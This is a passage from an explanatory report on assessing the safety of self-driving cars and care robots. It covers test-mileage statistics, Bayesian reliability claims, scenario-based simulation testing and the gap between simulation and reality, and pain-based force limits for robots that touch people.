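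n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the test must be about three times as long as the average interval between failures at the limit. At 99% confidence, the multiple is 4.6. Here, "95% confidence" means that a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. The probability that a system that has passed is safe may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how good the system was likely to be before the test.

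Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. American drivers had caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

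That case requires the fewest test miles, since it assumes no deaths. To measure a death rate, or show it is lower than the human rate, a developer needs enough deaths to count. Kalra and Paddock calculated the mileage this requires for deaths and for more common events.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
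|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test without any such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The size of the rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row also gives a fleet that really is 20% better an 80% chance of proving it. If a 50% chance were enough, about 5 billion miles would be needed for deaths. Smaller improvements are much harder to detect. If the cars were 5% better than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100.

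A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, questioned the assumption of a 100-car fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years instead of 400. The arithmetic is right, and fleets have grown since 2016. But a fleet of that size consists of cars in everyday use, so the evidence meant to justify releasing the cars would be collected only after their release.

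Injuries and crashes are frequent enough to measure much earlier than deaths, as the table shows, but it is less certain whether they predict deaths. A self-driving car might have fewer minor collisions than a human driver and still, on rare occasions, fail to detect a lorry at motorway speed.

The formula gives more manageable numbers for care robots. If a regulator wants 95% confidence that a lifting robot seriously injures fewer than one person per 100,000 transfers, the maker needs about 300,000 transfers without a serious injury. A fleet of 100 robots, each doing 20 transfers a day, would complete these in 150 days.

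However, a robot must be much safer than the limit to be likely to pass this test. One that injures someone every 200,000 transfers has half the injury rate the regulator allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 transfers without an injury. A 90% chance requires a true rate below about one injury in 2.8 million transfers. If one injury occurs, the maker can extend the test to about 474,000 transfers, and if there is no second injury, the results still support the original claim. The maker must set that rule in advance, because a company that can extend the test whenever it fails will pass too easily.

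The assumption of independent trials is also doubtful in a nursing home. If each resident needs four transfers a day, the 100 robots serve only 500 people in at most 100 buildings, and lift each person 600 times during the trial. The trial then provides good evidence about wear and repeated use, but much weaker evidence about a resident whose build or movements differ from those of the 500.

### The limits of testing

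Software engineers worried about the same arithmetic long before self-driving cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft control software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. Software that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

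Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models as a possible shortcut. Programmers test software, repair each fault they find and record how the failure rate falls. The model extends this trend to predict the rate after further repairs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

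*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are rarer and removing each brings less benefit. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

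A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a very serious one. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to gain confidence that it has not is to run the repaired software for a long time. The need for this is greater with a neural network, because retraining can change its response to images that have nothing to do with the original error, whereas a programmer who corrects one line can at least examine what else depends on it.

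Cars and care robots have less extreme targets than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the American death rate of 2013 was about one death in 4 million hours of driving. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability" for rates below one failure in 10 million hours. A car that only matched human drivers would fall just short of that threshold, while one ten times as safe would be well past it. A lifting robot allowed at most one serious injury in 100,000 transfers is far easier to test, so a trial of a few months can be worthwhile.

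Almost two decades after their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected that other writers had wrongly credited them with setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect and how much testing someone will pay for. Cheaper computers had already made very long simulated tests possible. With these tests, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted.

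### Combining test mileage with earlier evidence

The exposure formula gives the same result for a hasty prototype and a carefully engineered machine if their test records match, because it uses only those records. Bayesian inference can include what engineers know before testing. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises them as results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate. When a test produces few failures or none, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the parts of the prior that the assessor chose without justification.

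*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that evidence can support, such as 90% confidence that the design has met its target. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit this belief.

In the main example, a company aims for a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. Before road testing, it is 90% confident that its cars meet this target. It wants to be 95% confident that they are no worse than human drivers. The least favourable prior places the 90% probability exactly at the company's target and the remaining 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect.

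The company starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour and needs 19 to 1, which is the same as 95%. Let p be the human death rate per mile, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and let ε be the target, 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. After n miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^((p − ε)n). The company therefore needs

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. It is lower only because of the company's earlier confidence that it had met its target. If the company had started out only 10% confident, it would need 476 million miles.

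A death during testing greatly increases the mileage the conservative method requires. To claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the company would need 3.88 billion miles under this method, even with the 90% prior confidence. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand would require 1.15 billion. If the company starts with only the stated belief, no amount of driving without a death can support a claim that the rate is lower than its original target.

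The main difficulty is justifying the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the learned software with a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means, and counting how many similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as safe as their makers had believed. But Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting the necessary records, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that the expensive analyses behind decisions to authorise a system are often wrong. A regulator who accepts the developer's own 90% without such a track record is in effect letting the developer skip about 200 million miles of testing.

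*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that test results are independent, which may not hold in real test records. When failures occur in succession, the system needs a longer run of successes to restore confidence in it.

The other extension concerns the kind of failure that occurred, which was the problem with the two lifting robots. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a run-time monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Whether the log separates these two kinds of failure does not matter while the monitor makes no mistakes, but it matters a great deal after a single one.

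An assessor who knows only that a monitor failed once can regain the earlier confidence after enough further successes. A second assessor who has the same general beliefs but also knows the type of failure, such as a missed danger, may not. Those beliefs allow that a good monitor almost never misses a danger, so in the worst case the failure shows that this monitor is not a good one, and no number of later successes restores confidence. The first assessor is more confident only because the type of failure was missing from the log. The second can also regain confidence, but needs separate evidence that even good monitors occasionally make each type of mistake.

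Sorting failures by type takes judgement. If a car brakes and no collision follows, that does not show that braking was necessary, so engineers have to work out what would have happened if it had not braked. A nursing home has the same problem with its first robot, because some of the 100 refusals may have been correct, for example if a strap was in the wrong place.

### After an update or a move

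The exposure formula applies to trials of one system with one failure rate. Retraining the detector or moving the robot to another ward may change that rate. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

Frequent updates can therefore keep a maker from finishing a test. The 100 lifting robots need 150 days to support a limit of one serious injury in 100,000 transfers. If their maker changes the software every 30 days and restarts the count each time, the robots complete only 60,000 transfers with each version. That supports a limit of one in 20,000, which is five times the limit the regulator wanted.

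Discarding all the earlier evidence seems wasteful if the change is small. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of it a developer can keep. Suppose the company in their example has driven its 69 million miles in one city and wants to make the same claim about another. If it is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for its cars, it needs no further testing. If it is 99% sure, it must drive about 19 million miles there without a death. If it is 80% sure, it must drive about 170 million, which is more than it needed in the first city.

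That last result follows from the company's claims, although it looks absurd. The company gave a reason to expect safe driving in the first city, but claimed only that conditions in the second are probably no worse. Good results from the first city cannot remove the 20% doubt about whether they apply to the second.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reaches a more favourable result because it assumes more. In its example, a car stays in one city but moves from winter to summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car meets a strict target in each season and 90% confident that it performs no worse in summer. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot show whether the car performs worse in summer.

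For a care robot, the comparison of old and new settings may be the weakest step. Weather records show how much less it rains in summer. But a maker that moves a lifting robot from a rehabilitation ward, where patients follow instructions, to a dementia ward, where some may grab its arm or try to climb out, has little basis for claiming the new setting is no worse.

### The case for judging by averages

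The argument for judging self-driving cars by their average safety starts from the fact that human drivers go on killing people while developers delay release to perfect their cars. A death caused by a drunk driver is as bad as one caused by a software fault, so a policy that results in fewer total deaths is better. Someone who did not know whether they would be a passenger, a cyclist or a child at the kerb would have good reason to prefer the policy with the lowest overall risk.

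In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes their model as covering 500 scenarios for how quickly the cars would arrive, spread and improve. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored. At best it made little difference, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

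The immediate gain from a 10% improvement is modest. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 American road deaths in one year. Even if automated cars had done all the driving that year, they would have saved about 3,500 of those people. Most of the benefit in the model comes later, because releasing the cars earlier lets them improve sooner and the gains accumulate over decades.

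The comparison assumes that somebody can tell when the cars have become 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, demonstrating a 10% lower death rate with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 51 billion miles, or more than 2,300 years for a fleet of 100 cars. Together, the two reports imply that nobody can check by test driving whether cars have met the threshold in the policy that does best in the model.

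Developers release the cars that look good, so the safety estimates for released cars are more often too high than too low. A best estimate that a car is 10% safer therefore does not show that releasing it would save lives on average. If the estimate were as likely to be too low as too high, release would save lives on average, and the decision would not require 95% confidence.

The case for early release depends on how good developers' systems usually are and how reliable the assessments are, and *The Enemy of Good* takes both as given. Suppose a quarter of proposed systems are 10% safer than human drivers, the rest are 10% more dangerous, and an assessment classifies each system correctly 70% of the time. Of 1,000 proposed systems, 175 good ones and 225 bad ones would pass. The released systems would on average be slightly more dangerous than human drivers, even though each had been assessed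 as 10% safer. If half the proposed systems were good, the systems that passed the same assessment would on average be safer than human drivers.

Releasing a few cars first is a better answer. Even if the cars were twice as deadly as human drivers, a trial of one million miles would be expected to cause about 0.02 deaths. A few million miles would be enough to reveal a very poor injury record, and the developer could stop there. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference, with safe operation at each stage supporting the next. A small release can miss shared failures, since the fleet may run for months without experiencing a power cut or faulty update of the kind that would stop thousands of cars.

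The model's long-term gains also depend on cars getting safer as they gain experience. That is plausible, but an update can make a car worse. People on the road today bear the risk while most of the benefit goes to people in later years, a trade-off that Koopman and Widen regard as ethically controversial. They treat total risk as only one constraint among several. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) write that the robotaxi company Waymo also looks beyond total risk, setting separate criteria according to factors such as how severe a collision could be and what part its car played in the conflict.

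RAND's reasoning also applies to care robots, although its figures do not. Suppose carers lifting by hand drop five residents in every 100,000 transfers. The second robot, with two drops, would be an improvement, and a home that waited for a perfect machine would have three more drops per 100,000 transfers than one that used it. The argument weakens if the home can buy the first robot instead. Lifting by hand after each of that robot's 100 refusals would add only about 0.005 drops.

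## Scenario tests and simulation of driving systems

Most miles of ordinary driving reveal little about safety, because nothing dangerous happens in them. Developers therefore also design dangerous scenarios. They specify a road, its conditions and the movements of other road users, then run the driving system through many versions of the scenario. Most of these runs take place in simulation, where a collision can't hurt anyone, and the rest take place on test tracks and public roads.

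### A pedestrian behind a van

The search for hazardous scenarios begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list what the system should do and consider how each function could fail in each driving situation. For example, combining the failure "does not brake for a pedestrian" with the situation "drives past parked vehicles" produces a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The engineers rate the consequences by severity, likelihood and how easily someone could still prevent harm.

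Published test programmes supply further scenarios. In one from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, a cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction (*Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions*, 2026). Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 14 scenarios for city driving in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. These scenarios cover the types of collision that made up 63.3% of the crashes reported in one Michigan county in 2021.

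To turn a scenario into tests, engineers choose which quantities to vary. For a pedestrian who walks beside the road and suddenly crosses, Liu and colleagues varied the pedestrian's speed and distance from the car. If the scenario included a parked van, engineers could also vary the position of its corner, which determines when the car's sensors can first detect the person. The researchers graded each combination by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision. The distances in this table are a simplified illustration and assume that the car is travelling at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), brakes at once and has to stop before it reaches the pedestrian's path.

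| Grade | Braking needed (m/s²) | Distance to the pedestrian's path |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.33 | More than 38 m |
| Low risk | 0.33 to 1.96 | 6.4 to 38 m |
| Medium risk | 1.96 to 3.78 | 3.3 to 6.4 m |
| High risk | 3.78 to 7.06 | 1.8 to 3.3 m |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | Less than 1.8 m |

The researchers left out trivial cases, which are too easy to be informative, and infeasible ones, which no car could pass by braking. They took 33 cases from the remaining grades and ran each three times. The system failed a scenario if it collided in any of the three runs.

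Researchers tested Autoware.Universe, open-source software for level 4 driving, in 14 scenarios containing 783 cases. The software passed 6 of the scenarios, and 79% of the tests ended in a collision. It hit nobody in the 50 cases where the pedestrian used a marked crossing. The researchers gave the software the true positions of all road users, so the fault lay in a stage after sensing, such as prediction or planning.

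Avoiding a collision is the minimum requirement for passing, so Liu and colleagues also graded safety margins. If the car enters the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian has left it, they class the behaviour as aggressive. If it waits five seconds or more, they class it as ultra-conservative. Too much caution is also a risk, because unexpectedly hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

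Because the pedestrian test leaves out infeasible cases, it doesn't reveal whether the car should have been going more slowly. Whether a case is infeasible depends partly on the car's own speed. At 5 metres per second, a car cannot stop within 1.5 metres, but a car that had slowed to 3 metres per second beside the van would need to brake at only 3 m/s², which is a medium-risk case. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), by the same researchers, treats staying out of dangerous situations as a separate ability and tests it over whole trips.

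Small variations also make it harder for a carmaker to pass a test by tuning a car to one exact set-up. In Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), one variation sets the pedestrian's speed to 8 km/h and another shifts the starting position.

### Finding failures faster than random driving does

If a simulator reproduces real traffic faithfully, it also reproduces the rarity of crashes. Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then corrects the result. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in real traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic. After n runs, the estimated crash probability is

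P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ cᵢ · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not.

Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 involves an aggressive cut-in, and that a car crashes in 30% of those. A tester drawing encounters at random would need about a million to see 30 crashes. If the simulator puts an aggressive cut-in into every tenth encounter, 1,000 encounters are enough. Each crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash, because the simulator has made cut-ins a thousand times too common. Both methods give an estimate of 3 crashes per 100,000 encounters.

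Liu and colleagues apply this to whole trips. At each moment, their program takes every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make and multiplies how often human drivers make it by the chance that it would cause a crash. The program then makes the most threatening vehicle more likely to act dangerously. To estimate the chance of a crash, it uses a model of a human driver in place of the software under test. It therefore does little or nothing to raise the frequency of failures that a human driver would not have.

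The accuracy of the correction depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The simulated human drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and the researchers adjusted how often they do so to match real crash statistics. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. That agreement is reassuring, but it is not a fully independent check because of this tuning.

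Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, which took 936 hours of computing. Liu and colleagues estimated that it crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, ordinary simulated driving would also have found many failures, so accelerated methods matter more for systems that rarely fail.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while a program adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared three ways of choosing the errors.

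| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | 26 h 14 min |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | 5 h 32 min |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | 3 h 53 min |

Adaptive stress testing uses an adversary, a program that learns by trial and error which position errors cause a crash between a truck and another vehicle. The program loses points for improbable errors. If a run ends without a collision, it loses more points the further the truck stayed from the other vehicle. The most probable errors that still cause a crash therefore score best.

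Diffusion sampling uses a generative model, similar to those that produce images, to propose whole sequences of errors. The researchers kept the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, retrained the model on them and repeated the process. Each method needed 1,000 training runs, which took about 9 hours for adaptive stress testing and 13 for diffusion sampling.

Random testing produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts its failure rate below 0.15% at 95% confidence. Not counting training, adaptive stress testing therefore found collisions at least 600 times as often per run, and diffusion sampling about 20 times as often. But adaptive stress testing kept finding much the same failure, caused by improbable errors. The collisions found by diffusion sampling were more varied and came from much more probable errors. The researchers judged that five of these nine collisions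 were planner failures and the other four were physically unavoidable.

None of these percentages is the truck's failure rate in traffic, because two of the methods were designed to find harmful errors and all three modelled sensor errors at the worst accuracy the requirements allow.

Another method suits scenarios in which only a few quantities vary. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses the results so far to choose the next values to test. The aim is to find several separate regions of dangerous values, whereas a simpler search might stop after the first.

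### When the simulator and the track disagree

UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can lead a manufacturer to release a dangerous car.

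*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares real and simulated driving tests. The researchers drove a small model car around obstacles on an indoor track and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They tested a modular driving system, with separate stages for sensing, planning and control, and an end-to-end system, in which a single neural network turned camera images into driving commands. They also tried two hybrids of real and simulated testing. In one, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data.

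| Set-up | Modular system: failed runs | End-to-end system: failed runs | End-to-end system in an unfamiliar room: failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car and sensors | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Full simulation | 0 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| Real car, simulated sensors | 2 of 8 | 5 of 5 | Not tested |
| Mixed reality | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

The tests consisted of only a few runs with a toy-sized car. Chance could explain why the modular system failed four times on the real track and never in simulation, but it probably doesn't explain the end-to-end system's complete reversal. When the researchers gave the modular system the true obstacle positions, it stopped failing on the real track as well, so its failures had come from sensing. Liu and colleagues did the same with Autoware.Universe, so their crash rate leaves out sensing failures.

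The simulated model car also travelled 30% further than the real one for the same throttle commands, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. In a pedestrian test, errors of that size could change whether the car stops in time.

Other studies compare simulation with tests of full-size cars. Liu and colleagues drove a real Lincoln running Autoware.Universe around the Mcity track among virtual vehicles, and saw crashes like those in simulation. The software again received true positions, so the result supports the simulation of traffic and planning but not of sensing. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) compares a similar mix of virtual and physical testing with road data in five scenarios. Its traffic was broadly consistent with the road data but oscillated more.

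Simulated weather needs to be checked separately. For artificial rain, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends checking both whether the rain is realistic and whether it affects the car's perception as real rain does, rather than relying only on the rainfall figure set on the equipment.

Most research on this problem does not compare test verdicts. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 review, 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. More studies compared sensor data or driving behaviour. A simulator with convincing images can still give the wrong verdict near a braking limit. The review calls on researchers to publish matched simulated and physical runs and to report how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

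### Situations missing from the catalogue

Whole trips, simulated or real, can reveal problems that nobody wrote a scenario for. In some simulated laps, another car edged into a small roundabout, and Autoware.Universe planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Once engineers understand such a failure, they can add it to the catalogue and test later versions against it. The laps also exposed a fault already documented in the software's manual, in which the car stopped at a green light because it expected a vehicle facing a red light to keep going.

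Engineers can make discoveries in the same way with cars on public roads. Herd and colleagues describe shadow mode, in which a learned component processes real sensor data but does not control the car. Engineers can record its mistakes and sort them by situation without exposing anyone to them. If the car's estimated probability of rain is 70%, their method counts 0.7 of the result towards rain and 0.3 towards dry weather.

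A long catalogue can still give a false sense of completeness. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out, people easily mistake types they have not observed for types that do not exist. But a record of ordinary driving contains evidence about what it lacks. Suppose engineers sort n encounters into types, and Φ₁ types occur exactly once. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives the standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter is of a new type:

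M₀ ≈ Φ₁ / n

This works because an encounter taken out of the record has a type missing from the rest only if that type occurred exactly once. If 40 types each occur once in a record of 10,000 encounters, about one in 250 further encounters should be of a new type. A fleet with 10,000 encounters a day would then have about 40 such encounters a day at first.

The estimate assumes that future encounters come from the same mix of traffic as the record, so it does not cover a new city or a new kind of scooter. It also depends on how finely engineers divide the types. If they group all pedestrians together, a person in a wheelchair does not count as new. The estimate also gives only the chance of meeting something new, not the chance that the car would handle it safely.

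*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios must be recorded for a dataset to include, with a chosen confidence, every category above a certain frequency. A single category that accounts for one encounter in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of being absent from 30,000 encounters. But if a thousand categories are that rare, about 50 of them will be absent, and those 50 together account for one encounter in 200.

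Testers also need a rule for when to stop. If they keep checking the estimate and stop as soon as it looks low enough, it may be low only by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a bound that remains valid whenever testing stops. The paper applies it to AI models that auditors test on user interactions, but road testers face the same temptation to stop early.

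A single encounter with a situation is also weak evidence that a learned system can handle it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends Good–Turing reasoning from situations with no examples to include those with too few for reliable performance.

### Driving with one learned model, or by instruction

End-to-end systems are harder to test in parts. In a modular system, engineers can compare the list of detected pedestrians with the true list, or substitute the true list to find out which stage failed. A single network may not produce such a list, so the simulator must supply realistic camera images. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their review that real and synthetic images can look alike to people but produce different responses inside a network. Only eight of the studies they reviewed tested complete end-to-end driving systems, while 29 tested modular ones.

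Some newer models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, combine camera images with a request in ordinary language, such as "turn left here", to produce driving commands, often with an explanation in words. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* that a passenger's request can create a hazard. A car told to reverse might do so without checking properly for people behind it.

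A hazard analysis of SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator, extends the usual method to cover dangerous instructions. It lists what such an instruction could cause in nine situations, including changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. It also lists the expected results of safe instructions, since a car that refused every request would never obey a dangerous one but would be useless.

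Passenger instructions greatly enlarge the range of cases to test. Obeying "overtake" may be safe on an empty road but deadly before a bend, and a passenger can phrase the request in countless ways. Engineers can vary a pedestrian's speed in even steps, but wording has no comparable scale, so correct responses to ten phrasings are weak evidence that the system will respond correctly to an eleventh. The system's explanations of its actions are also a possible hazard, because a passenger may relax on hearing that the car is slowing down when it isn't.

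### How much a pass supports

A failure that engineers can reproduce on a track proves a defect, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software on the Mcity track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with each dummy. A car that failed one case in ten on average would still pass ten in a row about 35% of the time. The researchers meant only to show that such tests are practical on a real car.

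Testing more cases helps, but it still leaves gaps between them. Liu and colleagues calculate confidence in a pass by assuming that a system that handles one case will very probably handle similar ones. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian at 4 metres will probably stop at 4.1 metres. This assumption can fail for learned and complex software, as it did with the roundabout fault, which appeared only at particular positions.

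A pass also depends on what the test measures. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that a system can often satisfy safety checks by not moving forward, so tests must also check progress. Euro NCAP allows idealised perception in its virtual tests, according to the 2026 review of simulators, so a pass there does not show that a car's cameras would detect a pedestrian. Passing 95% of deliberately difficult cases does not mean that a car handles 95% of real ones, because testers chose those cases for their difficulty, not their frequency.

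Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) argue in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that safety analysis should shape a system's design from the start, and that developers cannot make a finished system safe simply by testing it more. For example, a car designed to slow down beside parked vans would also have more time to stop for something missing from the engineers' catalogue of test scenarios.

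## Laboratory tests and trials of robots that touch people

A care robot has to touch people to be useful. It holds a fork to someone's lips, pulls a sleeve over an elbow or takes the weight of an arm. Engineers therefore cannot treat every contact as a failure, as they could with a car, which can usually slow down when it meets something unexpected. They have to decide which contacts the task needs, how hard and how long the robot may press, and what it should do if the person moves.

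Stopping is also less reliably safe when a robot is touching someone. A robot that stops while a sleeve is twisted round a person's elbow leaves them caught, and one that lets go of a patient who is leaning on it may cause a fall. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a robot designed only to avoid contact may halt or back away so often that nobody can work with it.

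A robot's mistakes are more serious when the user is frail. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that traditional robot safety often assumes users who are attentive, trained and quick to respond. People who need care may be weak, anxious, or unable to speak clearly or follow what the robot is about to do. Someone with a spinal cord injury, for example, may not feel that their hand is trapped and may be unable to pull it away, which a healthy person would do without thinking.

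### How hard a robot may press

The best-known contact limits for robots come from factories, where ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, requires that unintended contact not go beyond the onset of pain. It distinguishes impact, in which the force rises and falls quickly, from pinching, in which the force builds up slowly and stays constant once the robot has stopped. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* reports that clamping and squeezing are the most common injuries from industrial robots, so pinching deserves particular attention.

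Most of the limits in the specification are preliminary and rest on unverified data from the literature. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) therefore measured pain thresholds in 112 volunteers at 28 points on the body for *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. For pinching, they used an algometer, a hand-cranked device that pushes a small block or pad into the body at one millimetre per second. The volunteer pressed a switch at the first slight pain, and a load cell recorded the force. For impacts, the researchers swung a pendulum against the body a little faster each time until the volunteer said it hurt.

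A simple model shows what determines the force of an impact. If the body behaves like a spring of stiffness c, and a robot part of effective mass m hits it at speed v, the energy of motion, ½mv², goes into compressing the spring. The peak force is then

F ≈ v√(mc)

If tissue is modelled as a spring, halving the robot's speed halves the force, and so does cutting the arm's mass to a quarter. Real tissue is more complicated, but Behrens and colleagues consider the estimate good enough for planning tests.

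They proposed new limits based on their measurements. The table lists some of the limits for blunt contact. Ten newtons (N) is roughly the weight of one kilogram.

| Part of the body | Pinching | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 40 N | 70 N |
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N |
| Abdomen | 60 N | 90 N |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 110 N |
| Forearm muscle | 100 N | 170 N |
| Thigh muscle | 140 N | 200 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |

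For narrower surfaces, where the same force does more damage, the researchers set limits on pressure rather than force. They measured pressure with a thin sensor film on a metal block 14 mm wide.

About three-quarters of the people tested would already feel pain at these limits, because each limit is the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds. In the researchers' statistical model, pinching at the temple becomes painful for one in ten people by about 10 N and for half by about 33 N, though only 19 volunteers took that test. The limits also assume a workforce that is 70% male. For a group of women, the same model lowers the pinching limit at the breastbone from about 80 N to about 51 N, a large difference for a nursing home where most residents are women.

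Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain, and none of their volunteers was injured. But the volunteers were aged 16 to 67, and doctors had excluded anyone whose medical condition might cause complications. The doctors also ruled out tests on the neck muscle, so the proposed limit there is an estimate based on the temple. An 85-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones may be injured at a force much closer to the one that first causes pain. A limit based on pain has no clear meaning for a person without sensation in the legs. The algometer also released the volunteer at the first pain, whereas a robot that supports a body may press on the same spot for many minutes.

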